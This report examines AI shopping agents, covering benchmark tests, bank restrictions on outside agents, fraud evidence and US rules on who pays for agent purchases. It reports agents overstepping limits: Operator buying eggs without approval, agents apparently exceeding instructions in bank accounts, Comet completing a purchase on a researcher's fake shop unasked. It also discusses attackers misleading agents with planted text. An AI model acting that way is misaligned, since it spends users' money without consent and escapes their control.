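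All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most shoppers with a current agent will be using a newer model. The good scores in the *Agent Money Benchmark* are encouraging, but its traps were dishonest prices, charges and deliveries, so an agent that scored well might still obey planted instructions.

The marketplace test supports the fear that an agent could pay the wrong business, which is one form of theft. It included no card numbers, so it did not test whether an attacker could obtain the user's card details. The simulation also lacked payment tokens limited to a single shop, which would block many redirected payments.

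There is even less evidence on leaked data. The closest result is Yan's finding that about a third of the people who decided on every action let the agent read bank transactions it did not need for the task. This gives an attacker more to steal, but nobody in the study tried to steal the data.

### What a mock shop leaves out

Researchers decide how many dishonest sellers an agent will meet, so the failure rates in these tests are not the rates a shopper should expect. The share of purchases that go wrong is the chance that an agent meets a dishonest seller multiplied by the chance that the seller fools it. Suppose one seller in 200 asks for a second payment, and an agent pays in 48% of those cases, the average in the *Agent Money Benchmark*. The agent would then pay twice on about one in 400 purchases. If sellers learned that agents pay twice, more of them might ask for a second payment,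 and the rate would rise.

A mock shop also makes some parts of shopping too easy. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, all the information the agent needed was on one page. On a real site, it might have to open product pages, compare delivery dates and get past a fraud filter that blocks automated shoppers. Nor can a mock shop show whether the buyer will like the product once it arrives, since a chair can match its description and still be uncomfortable.

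The tests also leave out other protections, such as a card issuer that might stop a suspicious payment or a chargeback that the customer might win. Most of the tests lack a human comparison, so they cannot show whether an agent would do worse than its user. People also favor products at the top of the page and sometimes overpay.

The main limitation of these experiments is that participants could not lose their own money. People supervising a simulated agent would not be billed for its purchases, and even in *Project Deal* the company supplied the budget. None of the studies followed shoppers after an agent had wasted their own money, which is when research on algorithm aversion suggests trust would fall most sharply. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving people a real budget and an agent that occasionally buys the wrong thing, then comparing how many use it again with and without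 a prompt refund.

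## What agent purchases and bank restrictions show

Nobody in the experiments risked their own money, but by the autumn of 2026 some Americans were giving agents real card numbers and even their bank passwords. People's actual spending through agents should be better evidence than their survey answers, but companies have published very little data on it. Several banks also began blocking agents in October, so completed purchases reflect the banks' decisions as well as their customers'.

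### How many purchases agents complete

No card network, shop or agent company appears to have published a running total of completed agent purchases. Visa came closest in December 2025, when it announced that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases initiated by agents. That is less than a second of Visa's normal traffic, which exceeds 200 billion payments a year. The purchases were part of a trial before Muse or ChatGPT Wallet existed, and the number must be far higher by now.

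Shops publish figures for visits more often than for purchases. The British retailer John Lewis said in September 2026 that AI agents' share of searches had risen to 2.5%, from 0.3% a year earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Those searches may not have led to any purchases. An agent comparing desk chairs might run twenty searches where a person would run two, and then hand the user a link. If agents needed ten times as many searches per order as people do, 2.5% of searches would produce about 0.25% of orders.

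Many UK online retailers think AI agents are already buying from them, according to the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which is based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at such companies. They may well be right, but they would struggle to prove it, because an agent's order can look like the customer's own. Even if Visa or Mastercard published a total for agent purchases, it would be a minimum, because it would leave out most of those made without a registered token.

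Charles Schwab, the brokerage and bank, blocks Meta's Muse from customer accounts dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). This is a tiny number given Schwab's tens of millions of accounts, and a single agent that keeps retrying could cause several of the blocks. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognizes, so it may miss other attempts.

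These figures suggest that completed agent purchases were still rare at the end of 2025. They don't narrow the estimate that 2% to 20% of adults use an agent every week to carry out tasks.

### ChatGPT's Instant Checkout

Instant Checkout, OpenAI's first attempt at selling products inside ChatGPT, was short-lived. It launched in September 2025 and let US users buy from Etsy sellers and Shopify merchants without leaving the chat. OpenAI soon added partnerships with Walmart and PayPal. FStech's *Banks, bots and buying* reported that the PayPal agreement was expected to connect tens of millions of merchants by 2026.

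The feature required fairly little trust because the user chose the product and confirmed the order. This is much closer to ordinary online shopping than to an autonomous purchase.

But early in 2026, OpenAI stopped handling these transactions directly and began sending buyers to other companies' apps. Shares in Expedia and Booking rose sharply at the news, according to Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift*, presumably because investors had expected ChatGPT to take business from travel sites.

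American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* quotes an outside analyst, Grealish, who attributed the retreat to "trust deficits and data friction". Data friction can arise because merchants describe back orders and pre-orders differently and set different thresholds for free shipping. If ChatGPT shows a chair at $280 with free delivery and the shop then adds $20, a shopper may give up out of irritation rather than distrust. OpenAI could help separate the two explanations by publishing how many people started a checkout, how many abandoned it at the payment step, and how often the price or stock was wrong.

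OpenAI's next steps suggest that it did not see nervous shoppers as the main obstacle. In June 2026, Visa connected Visa Intelligent Commerce, its payment system for agents, to OpenAI's models so that agents could pay with tokens. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* quotes Marco Mahrus, OpenAI's head of partnerships and commerce, who said agents would "play an increasingly important role" in tasks that involve money. ChatGPT Wallet followed in November.

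Because the wallet's tokens work with a shop's existing checkout, OpenAI depends less on connecting merchants to ChatGPT one by one. OpenAI returned to payments but changed how it reached shops, which fits the data explanation better than the trust explanation. This evidence is only indirect, because a company with an agent to sell would probably keep trying even if many shoppers were nervous.

### The banks' warning and the October blocks

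On September 22, NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, New Zealand's ASB Bank and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia set out principles for agents that shop. The banks said customers were enthusiastic about these agents, but that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections.

The banks also said that consumers worried that an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to scams, and did not know whom to contact if something went wrong.

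The risks the banks listed included agents asking for customers' card details and typing them into websites, and agents steering people towards payment methods with weaker protections. The banks planned to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent is involved in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customer data. They also wanted shoppers and merchants to be free to choose between services that work with one another.

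JPMorgan Chase, which The Express Tribune does not name among the six, went further. On an October 13 earnings call, its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank was blocking some services that let customers share their login so that an agent could move money. He called this kind of login sharing insecure. JPMorgan also said it was working on a safer way to let agents in, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) gives Muse as an example of the agents the bank was keeping out.

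Within about a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and Schwab were also restricting outside agents. PYMNTS reports that all four companies "said" agents could not move customers' money, but the evidence is more direct for some than for others. Citi confirmed in a statement that it does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) cites an unnamed person for Bank of America's restrictions. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly that he wanted "a human in the loop" before money left an account. Muse and ChatGPT Wallet already meet that condition for card purchases.

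On October 22, Axios reported that major banks had found outside agents in customer accounts and that some seemed to be going beyond their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Morgan Stanley had started blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms.

In the cases Axios described, customers had given their own logins to the agents, so the agents that news reports called "unauthorized" had the customer's authorization but not the bank's. Axios reporter Madison Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that many customers had simply given a username or password to an agent the bank had not vetted, against its terms of service. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) describes banks as "deleting" the agents, but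 a bank that locks an agent out of an account does not delete the software, which runs on another company's computers.

By October 26, Beliūnas counted six large firms that had restricted outside agents, including Wells Fargo, which planned to treat an agent's actions as the customer's own from November 24. Around the same date, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported that big banks were telling customers they might have to pay for an agent's errors.

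This news may have affected the SEON survey, which came out on November 5. If the interviews took place in late October, respondents had just seen two weeks of headlines about rogue agents in bank accounts, and some of the 50% may have been reacting to them. Interviews in September would have avoided this problem.

### Card payments in November and December

On November 13, the Wall Street Journal revealed JPMorgan's separate block on typed-in card numbers. PYMNTS reported that agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi. Two people equally willing to let an agent buy a desk chair could therefore have had different results on the same day if one had a Chase card and the other a Citi card.

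JPMorgan does not seem to object to all card payments by agents. *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a December 7 report by The Information that the bank was in talks with leading technology companies to build Chase cards into their agents. This report came 24 days after the report of the card block. The talks may not produce a deal, but they suggest that JPMorgan wants agents to pay in a way it can recognize and control.

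| Company | Outside agents in customer accounts | Agents paying with its credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Blocked if the customer gives the agent the card number; reportedly in talks on building cards into agents |
| Bank of America | Restricted | Already happening |
| Citigroup | Not allowed to log in or make transactions; approved services can read account data | Already happening |
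| Capital One | No block reported | Already happening |
| Wells Fargo | Restricted | Not reported |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked | Not reported |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked, including Muse | Not reported |

Bank of America restricts agents, while agents shop with its cards. The two are consistent because a card gives an agent much less power than a bank login does.

### Security as a reason

The banks' main stated reason for the restrictions is security, and much of their reasoning is convincing. Two industry leaders said at a conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Those controls typically check for signs such as an unfamiliar device or location. Muse's web browser runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so its login to a bank can look very much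 like a login by a thief with a stolen password.

Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* emphasizes that banks also have trouble telling whether an agent is doing what the customer asked. Some agents have phoned bank call centers. Chase's *AI enabled scams to look out for* adds that criminals now use "bad bots" that imitate the bots people use for shopping. These imitations become harder to detect as a bank lets in more agents.

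Banks' blocks on agents are not evidence that agents often go wrong, because a bank may want to block them even if nearly all are harmless. Suppose a bank sees 1,000 logins by agents, and ten belong to thieves who would each take $2,000. If the bank would have to refund the stolen money, blocking every agent saves it $20,000, while most of the inconvenience falls on the 990 honest customers.

### What the banks stand to lose

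Agents also threaten bank profits. Sunil mentions a worry among banks that agents will move customers' idle cash into accounts that pay more interest. An agent could check rates every morning, which few people do. A customer who moves $10,000 from an account paying 0.5% to one paying 4% gains $350 a year, and the bank loses a cheap source of money to lend.

McKinsey's *The end of inertia* identifies deposits and credit cards as the most exposed parts of banking because both depend on customers not bothering to switch. McKinsey sells advice to banks, so it has an incentive to exaggerate the threat, but its argument is sound. JPMorgan and Schwab are both blocking outside agents while building tools that could compete with them. JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash, which sweeps customers' money between accounts, and Schwab is introducing Charley.

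Banks could also charge agent companies for access. In 2025 JPMorgan fought with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, over the volume of data requests. JPMorgan found that only 13% of the requests to its systems came from customers making transactions. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that the dispute ended in a paid agreement. Beliūnas had predicted that banks would treat agents similarly by blocking unidentified ones, building their own and later selling access. By late October, he thought they had done the first two and were negotiating the third.

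Another fear is that people will stop opening their bank's app. Daniela Hawkins, a partner at the consulting firm Capco, told American Banker that banks that fail to adapt could become "a ledger in the background". The investment apps Coinbase and Robinhood already let customers bring their own agents, so a bank that keeps agents out may still lose some deposits. The same article reports a TD Bank survey in which 55% of Americans used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier. Part of that steep rise is probably due to a change in the question, but bankers who believe the figures have good reason to worry.

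Profit alone does not explain everything the banks did. Citi lets approved services read account data, and other banks are allowing or considering similar access for agents. An agent that can see a balance can tell the customer that it is earning too little, so a bank concerned only with keeping deposits would have reason to block this access too. However, the bank would still benefit from making customers move the money themselves.

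The November card block is better evidence of a sincere security concern than the October account blocks. Keeping agents out of accounts protects a bank's deposits, but refusing card payments loses it the fee that card issuers earn on each purchase. At a fee of 2%, for example, JPMorgan would give up $6 by declining payment for a $300 chair. A bank would not normally refuse that income unless it expected fraud, disputes or refunds to cost more, or hoped a short block would win it better terms.

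### How agent companies answer

The agent companies' main answer is that their systems keep card numbers and passwords away from the agent. But when Amazon barred Meta's Muse agent in September, it said the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS. Amazon and Meta could both be right if Meta's system stores the password but keeps it from the AI model.

These assurances do not address the banks' other worry, which is what an agent does after it has signed in. For example, it could send money to the wrong account even if it does not know the password.

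Some banks are also working with AI companies. Beliūnas writes that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design an official route into accounts for Meta. Bank of America is drafting rules with agent developers on who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes.

### Confirmed losses, tests and warnings

Reports of agents wasting or losing their users' money are scarce, and the best-known case is minor. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen without asking him, for a total of $31.43. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for approval before buying anything, and it acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. Fowler received the eggs, and nobody had cheated him or the agent, so this was a mistaken purchase rather than fraud.

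The October reports about bank accounts could be much more serious, but they do not name a customer who lost money or give the amount of any loss. They also do not define "beyond instructions". If an agent told to "sort out my bills" paid one early, the bank, the customer and the agent company might disagree about whether it had exceeded its instructions.

Researchers have shown that an agent can buy from a fake shop. In August 2025 the security company Guardio built an imitation Walmart site and told Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI agent, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved card details and completed the order without asking the user to confirm. No customer lost anything, because Guardio controlled the shop. Guardio sent Comet straight to the fake site, so the test didn't cover whether the agent would find such a shop itself. Guardio also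 sells protection against scams, so it has a commercial interest in showing the risk.

More recent evidence suggests that agents could find such shops by themselves. Ask Silver, a UK scam-detection service, found fraudulent sites posing as established British retailers among ChatGPT's recommended shopping results, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. The finding points to a risk but does not establish that anyone lost money. People who click on those results are also at risk, though they might notice a strange web address that an agent trusting the recommendation might not check.

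The shortage of confirmed losses is only weak evidence that agents are safe. A customer whose bank refunds a bad charge has little reason to tell a journalist, and a customer who gave a card number to both an agent and a dozen shops may never find out which one leaked it. No one can calculate a loss rate without knowing how many purchases agents have made. If agents had completed 300 purchases without fraud, the true fraud rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, and after 10,000 it could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, using the standard 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the number of purchases. Criminals may also target agents more once more people use them, so an early rate could underestimate later fraud.

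### Fraud without agents

Agents would be entering a market where fraud is already common. In a Pew Research Center survey from April 2025, 73% of US adults said they had experienced an online scam or attack. About 48% had found fraudulent charges on a credit or debit card, and 36% had bought something online that never arrived or was counterfeit.

These figures cover any time in a person's life, so they can't be compared directly with a failure rate per purchase. If SEON's respondents resembled Pew's, nearly half had already had a thief use their card, almost certainly without an agent involved. Some of the discomfort may come from that experience, because giving the card number to anyone else looks like another chance for theft.

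Ordinary fraud will also make agents look more dangerous than they are. Suppose 5% of cardholders have a fraudulent charge in a typical year and a million cardholders start using agents. About 50,000 of them would have a fraudulent charge that year even if agents added no risk, and many might blame the agent. To measure the added risk, a card issuer would need to compare agent users with similar customers who shop as often without an agent. Issuers have the data to do this, at least for purchases where they can recognize the agent.

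Agents could reduce some kinds of fraud if they replace ordinary card numbers with single-use ones. Whether that outweighs the new risks is unknown.

### Why low use does not prove fear

Mastercard attributes the slow start mostly to consumers. Its *The race for intent, consent* calls the gap between what agents can do and what people will delegate "the binding constraint", and says only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. Mastercard sells systems meant to make agent payments trustworthy, so it benefits if lack of trust is the problem.

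Even a willing person's purchase appears in the data only if the person has an agent that can pay, the shop admits the agent, the bank approves the card, and the agent completes the order. As an invented example, if 100 people would let an agent buy a chair, 60 of them have an agent that can pay, half of the shops admit it, banks approve 80% of the payments, and agents complete 70% of the orders, then only about 17 people get their chair (100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7). Fairly ordinary obstacles would stop more than four-fifths of the purchases even though all 100 people were willing.

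Amazon's ban on Muse is enough to keep that agent's users from using it for a large part of American online shopping. Some people may find the service too slow or enjoy choosing products themselves. Even a person who trusts the agent may dislike how it pays. PYMNTS Intelligence found that 52% of consumers want to choose the payment method when an agent reaches the checkout on a $300 purchase.

High use would not prove trust either. Some people have given agents their bank passwords, which is riskier than giving them a credit card, even though most people tell pollsters they are wary. These may be different people. The US has roughly 270 million adults, so if 0.5% of them shared a bank login with an agent, that would be more than a million people, enough to create a lot of work for banks but too few to change survey results much.

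Early users probably differ from most people. ChatGPT Wallet started with subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, who already liked AI enough to pay for it and could probably afford a $300 mistake. PYMNTS reports that 37% of AI "power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances and banking, but power users by definition use AI more than most people do. Early buyers may also start with cheap, familiar products. Successful purchases by this group would be weak evidence of how a retired person on a tight budget would fare when buying a flight through an agent.

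JPMorgan may soon provide a better test. If its talks succeed and agents start paying with Chase cards, the bank's customers will face one less obstacle while their attitudes stay roughly the same. Stripe or OpenAI could compare agent purchases by Chase and Citi cardholders before and after the change. If Chase customers quickly caught up with Citi customers, the block had been holding them back. If they still bought very little through agents, the more likely explanations would be that they fear using agents or like doing their own shopping.

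## Who bears the loss when an agent's purchase goes wrong

In the SEON survey, 65% of people with an opinion said the agent company should take responsibility for a fraudulent purchase. But two US federal regulations divide losses between the customer and the bank, and card network rules often pass the bank's share on to the shop. The agent company usually pays only if it has promised to or if the user wins a separate claim against it.

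### Credit cards

Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for both regulations, publishes it with official comments on applying it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, or less if the thief obtained less than that before the cardholder told the issuer. The issuer can charge the $50 only if it has provided a way to identify the card's user. A card number and security code are not enough, so the cardholder owes nothing if a thief shops online with only the details printed on the card.

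Use of a card is unauthorized only if the person who used it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers whatever that permission reasonably includes. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that someone has permission. Whether any of these applies depends on state law.

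Under one official comment, a cardholder who lends a card to a family member or coworker owes the full amount even if that person goes beyond what the cardholder allowed, unless the cardholder had already told the issuer that the person no longer had permission. Another comment treats a purchase as unauthorized if someone initiated it through fraud or robbery.

Cardholders can also dispute a charge they authorized. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* covers goods that the customer did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, including late deliveries and wrong items. It does not cover disputes about the quality of goods the customer has accepted. The issuer must receive written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, up to 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, the customer can withhold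 the disputed amount, and the issuer cannot report it as overdue.

This right extends to purchases through a payment intermediary if the intermediary charges the user's card at the time of purchase and for the same amount. That matters for wallets such as Stripe's Link, which may pay the shop with a one-time virtual card and charge the user's own card.

If an accepted chair is defective, the cardholder may be able to raise their claim against the shop with the card issuer. They must first try to settle it with the shop, and the right covers only the part of the price they have not yet paid off. The purchase must also exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law also determines where an online purchase takes place.

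### Debit cards and bank accounts

Regulation E, the rule for debit cards and bank accounts, gives less protection to customers who are slow to report a problem. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, as in force in June 2026, sets the limits below. In them, an "access device" is a card, code or other means of getting into an account.

| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can owe |
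|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that an access device was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | No limit on further transfers after the 60 days, until the customer tells the bank |

The bank can charge the higher amounts only for transfers that an earlier report from the customer would have prevented. If no access device was lost or stolen, the customer owes nothing for transfers made up to the 60-day deadline (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*).

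Regulation E also gives buyers a weaker remedy when goods never arrive. *Disputed Territory* (2020), by the credit union association NAFCU, notes that Regulation Z, unlike Regulation E, lets customers recover money for undelivered goods. A debit card user may still win a chargeback under the card network's own rules.

The most important exception for AI agents is in Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer. The CFPB text excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the access device, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. Until then, the customer is "fully liable" even for transfers that go beyond what they allowed. Deleting an agent from a phone would therefore not end the customer's liability if the agent company still had the login. The customer would also need to tell the bank.

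When a criminal tricks a customer into revealing a password, the customer has not "given" it in this sense, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. Carelessness does not increase what the customer owes, and a bank's contract cannot remove rights that the law provides. Wells Fargo's plan to treat an agent's actions as the customer's own therefore cannot make the customer liable for every theft through an agent, though it might help the bank argue that the customer had given the agent permission.

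### Whether an agent has its user's authority

Lawyers disagree about how clearly these rules apply to an agent's mistakes. The law firm Goodwin considers disputes between a user and a bank "largely settled" in the bank's favor. Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) says that anyone who gives payment credentials to somebody else, including an AI, is generally responsible for the result. But *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, calls it "at best, unclear" whether permission to make purchases gives an agent authority to use the card.

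The case for making the user pay rests mainly on the comments about family members and coworkers. Giving an agent a card and a vague request is much like lending the card to a teenager. Apparent authority also counts under Regulation Z, and an agent with a working card and the user's address will look authorized to a shop. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists the rules on exceeded authority among the possible grounds for holding users responsible for what their agents do.

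A purchase is also not unauthorized, by definition, if the user benefited from it. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case in which a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his card account could not claim that the use was unauthorized. A chair delivered to the user's home might also count as a benefit, even if it is the wrong chair.

In the user's favor, Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. The standard legal definition of agency also requires the agent to consent to act for someone, which a program arguably cannot do. Besides, the comments were written about people whom the cardholder knows and can judge, but few users could predict that their agent will favor products in the top row of a page.

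But the argument about the word "person" can also work against the customer. Both regulations define an unauthorized payment as one made by a person other than the customer. If the agent is not a person, the bank can reply that the customer made the purchase using software. If the "person" is the agent company, the customer gave that company access, so the exception for exceeded authority applies. Either way, the customer bears the loss unless they can point to someone who clearly lacked permission, such as a criminal.

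Payment tokens give the user another argument, because the agent never receives the card number. But the user did add the card to a wallet, which may belong to the agent company. The burden of proof may help the user more, because the law requires the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorized. If the card number was typed in, the bank may have little evidence of what the user told the agent to do.

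Debit card users can also dispute an "incorrect" transfer. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) raises the example of an agent that uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. It is hard to call that transfer incorrect, because the mistake was in the order and the bank would have sent the right amount to the restaurant that requested it.

Goodwin's reading seems stronger for an ordinary shopping mistake, but the Consumer Bankers Association's doubts are more convincing when an attacker has misled the agent or taken it over.

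### What regulators and Congress have done

The CFPB could settle much of this by adding a comment about AI agents to each regulation. As of November 2026, regulators had not applied the authority test to agents, and no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK dealt specifically with agent purchases, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells chargeback software.

Regulators are working on related rules. In August 2025 the CFPB began reconsidering who can obtain a customer's bank data as their representative, and whether a representative should have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. That work continued into 2026. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* says the result will affect which AI companies can work with bank data, but not who pays for a purchase the user did not want. Regulators also updated their guidance on how banks manage the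 risks of the models they use, but did not address generative AI, according to Backbase's *Agentic payments and the liability gap regulators haven't closed*.

Congress's main debates about AI have not focused on payments by agents, according to Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*. The Consumer Bankers Association judged in January that new federal rules were unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration wanted AI to develop freely. Courts may well answer the authority question before Congress or regulators do.

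### One $300 purchase in five cases

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a black desk chair for no more than $300, and the agent spends exactly $300. The user pays with a Visa or Mastercard credit card in the first four cases and with a debit card in the fifth.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the right chair, but the user regrets it | The user, unless the shop accepts a return | Very sure |
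| The agent orders the wrong chair | The user, unless the shop accepts a return or loses a chargeback | Fairly sure about the law, less sure about the outcome |
| A fake shop fools the agent and sends nothing | The fake shop's payment processor or bank, after a chargeback | Fairly sure |
| A criminal takes over the agent and buys a television | The card issuer or the shop | Very sure if the criminal logged in, unsure if planted text misled the agent |
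| A criminal does the same with a debit card | The bank or the shop, except for up to $50 in most cases | Fairly sure if the criminal logged in, unsure if planted text misled the agent |

A user who merely regrets the chair has no good legal claim, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The return policy therefore matters, but the AI models that Shimizu and colleagues tested rarely avoided final-sale purchases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that some disappointed users will try a chargeback anyway. They may succeed if they describe the problem as a failed delivery and the shop has poor records.

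If a user ends up with the wrong chair, who bears the loss depends on whether the shop or the agent made the mistake. If the agent orders a black chair and the shop sends a white one, the shop has broken the agreement and the user should get a refund. But if the agent orders a white chair by mistake and the shop sends it, the shop has done what it agreed to do. The order probably binds the user, because most states have adopted a law under which software can form a contract even if no human reviews it.

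The user would have an even weaker case if they had approved a screen that showed a white chair. The result is similar under UK law, where customers are ordinarily bound once they authenticate a payment, even if an AI system chose the goods (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

In practice, though, the shop may end up paying for the agent's mistake. Goodwin thinks a customer could plausibly argue that the agent exceeded its authority, and a shop that loses too many chargebacks risks penalties from its payment processor. Some shops will find it cheaper to refund a single $300 chair than to dispute the customer's claim.

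A credit card user whose agent buys from a fake shop does not need to prove that the payment was unauthorized, because failure to deliver is itself a billing error. If the shop has disappeared, its payment processor or bank usually covers the chargeback. The main danger is missing the 60-day deadline to dispute the charge. A fake shop that promises delivery in four months could keep the user waiting past that deadline, although the card network may allow more time.

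A criminal who signs in to the user's agent and buys a television has no authority, and the user gets no benefit, so the user should owe nothing under Regulation Z. If the criminal got through a fingerprint or face check, the issuer might argue that the check identified the cardholder, but it could still charge the user no more than $50. When investigating, the issuer can look at past purchases and the delivery address, and a television sent to a stranger's house would be good evidence for the user.

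The result is less certain if the criminal never signed in but planted text that led the user's own agent to buy the television. Regulation Z's comment on fraud covers a person who obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A court could decide that the attacker initiated the purchase by deceiving the agent. It could also decide that the agent had permission to use the card and exceeded that permission, in which case the user pays.

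For debit cards, one of the CFPB's examples closely resembles the case of the criminal who signs in. A thief hacks into a customer's phone and pays through a mobile wallet, and the CFPB treats the transfer as unauthorized. Planted text is a bigger problem for debit users than for credit card users, because Regulation E's comment on fraud mentions only a person who obtained the access device and has no equivalent of "otherwise initiated the transaction".

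If the takeover counts as unauthorized, the debit card user will usually owe $50 or less. Reporting late doesn't change what the user owes for a single $300 purchase made before they learned of the theft. But a user who knows about the theft and waits a week to report it could owe the full $300 if the criminal buys the television on the fifth business day. The debit card user also goes without the money while the bank investigates, whereas a credit card user can withhold payment.

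All five results apply when the agent paid by card or from a bank account. Some agents can also pay with stablecoins, digital tokens that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. FBT Gibbons describes one such system, x402 from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which settles payments instantly and gives the customer no right to a chargeback. If the agent paid a fake shop this way, the user would probably lose the whole $300.

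### Claims against the agent company

The agent company does not have to pay first under any of these results. A user who wants money from it would need separate grounds, such as a broken promise in its terms of service, a defective product or negligence.

Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in fall 2025 doubted that many users would succeed. Users rarely read the terms and cannot negotiate them. Most online services also use arbitration clauses that stop customers from suing as a group, and few people would pursue a $300 claim alone. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a state attorney general could act for many users at once if an agent's mistakes amounted to an unfair or deceptive practice.

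Goodwin considers the dispute between the user and the agent company the unsettled one, because no statute covers it. The result would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. For example, an agent might book a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that any sensible request for a ticket implies that the traveler must be able to use it.

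Terms of service could settle such questions in advance. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026) recommends that they state what counts as a booking error, how the company will verify one, how soon the customer must report it and which costs the company will cover. The value of a refund promise depends on these details. If an agent books the wrong hotel for $300 and a last-minute replacement costs $900, a $300 refund still leaves the traveler paying $600 more than planned.

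Federal law may put more responsibility on an agent company that also runs a wallet. Under Regulation E, a company can count as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. The CFPB gives the example of a mobile wallet that pays from a customer's debit card. Such a company must investigate errors that customers report and respect the limits on customers' liability. An agent company could meet this test if its wallet pays from debit cards or bank accounts. Even then, it would have to refund unauthorized transfers but not purchases that the agent chose badly.

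### Card network rules

The card networks' rules are often more generous than the law. The major networks promise that customers owe nothing for most unauthorized transactions, which would usually remove the remaining $50 in the debit card case. These promises cover only transactions that count as unauthorized, so they don't settle what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions.

Card network rules traditionally recognize two kinds of payment. In one, the customer takes part at the time of payment. In the other, the shop charges a saved card under an earlier agreement, as with a monthly subscription. When an agent buys on its own from a shop the user has never visited, the payment fits neither kind.

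By April 2026, Visa had added agent purchases to its main rulebook. The rules require identity checks that follow Visa's specifications and a token issued for the purpose. According to Goodwin, agent companies must also register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user set and keep records. Following these rules protects a company from Visa's penalties but not from a customer's lawsuit. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons, although Mastercard has separate programs for them.

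Banks can also limit their losses by refusing some agent payments, as JPMorgan does.

### American Express's refund for agent errors

American Express has gone furthest towards covering an agent's mistakes. In April 2026, it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which it called the first commitment of its kind. American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues many of its own cards.

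The terms, in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, cover purchases that differ from what the cardholder authorized. They have several conditions:

- The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its software kit.
- American Express must have received the purchase instructions from the agent, after the cardholder authenticated them.
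- The cardholder must first try to return the item, if the shop allows returns.

If an eligible agent bought a white chair after the user had authenticated a request for a black one, American Express would refund the $300 and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error, which would change the result in the second case. A user who regrets a black chair would get nothing, because the agent bought what the user requested. A user who asked only for "a decent desk chair" would also get nothing, since almost any chair would match that request.

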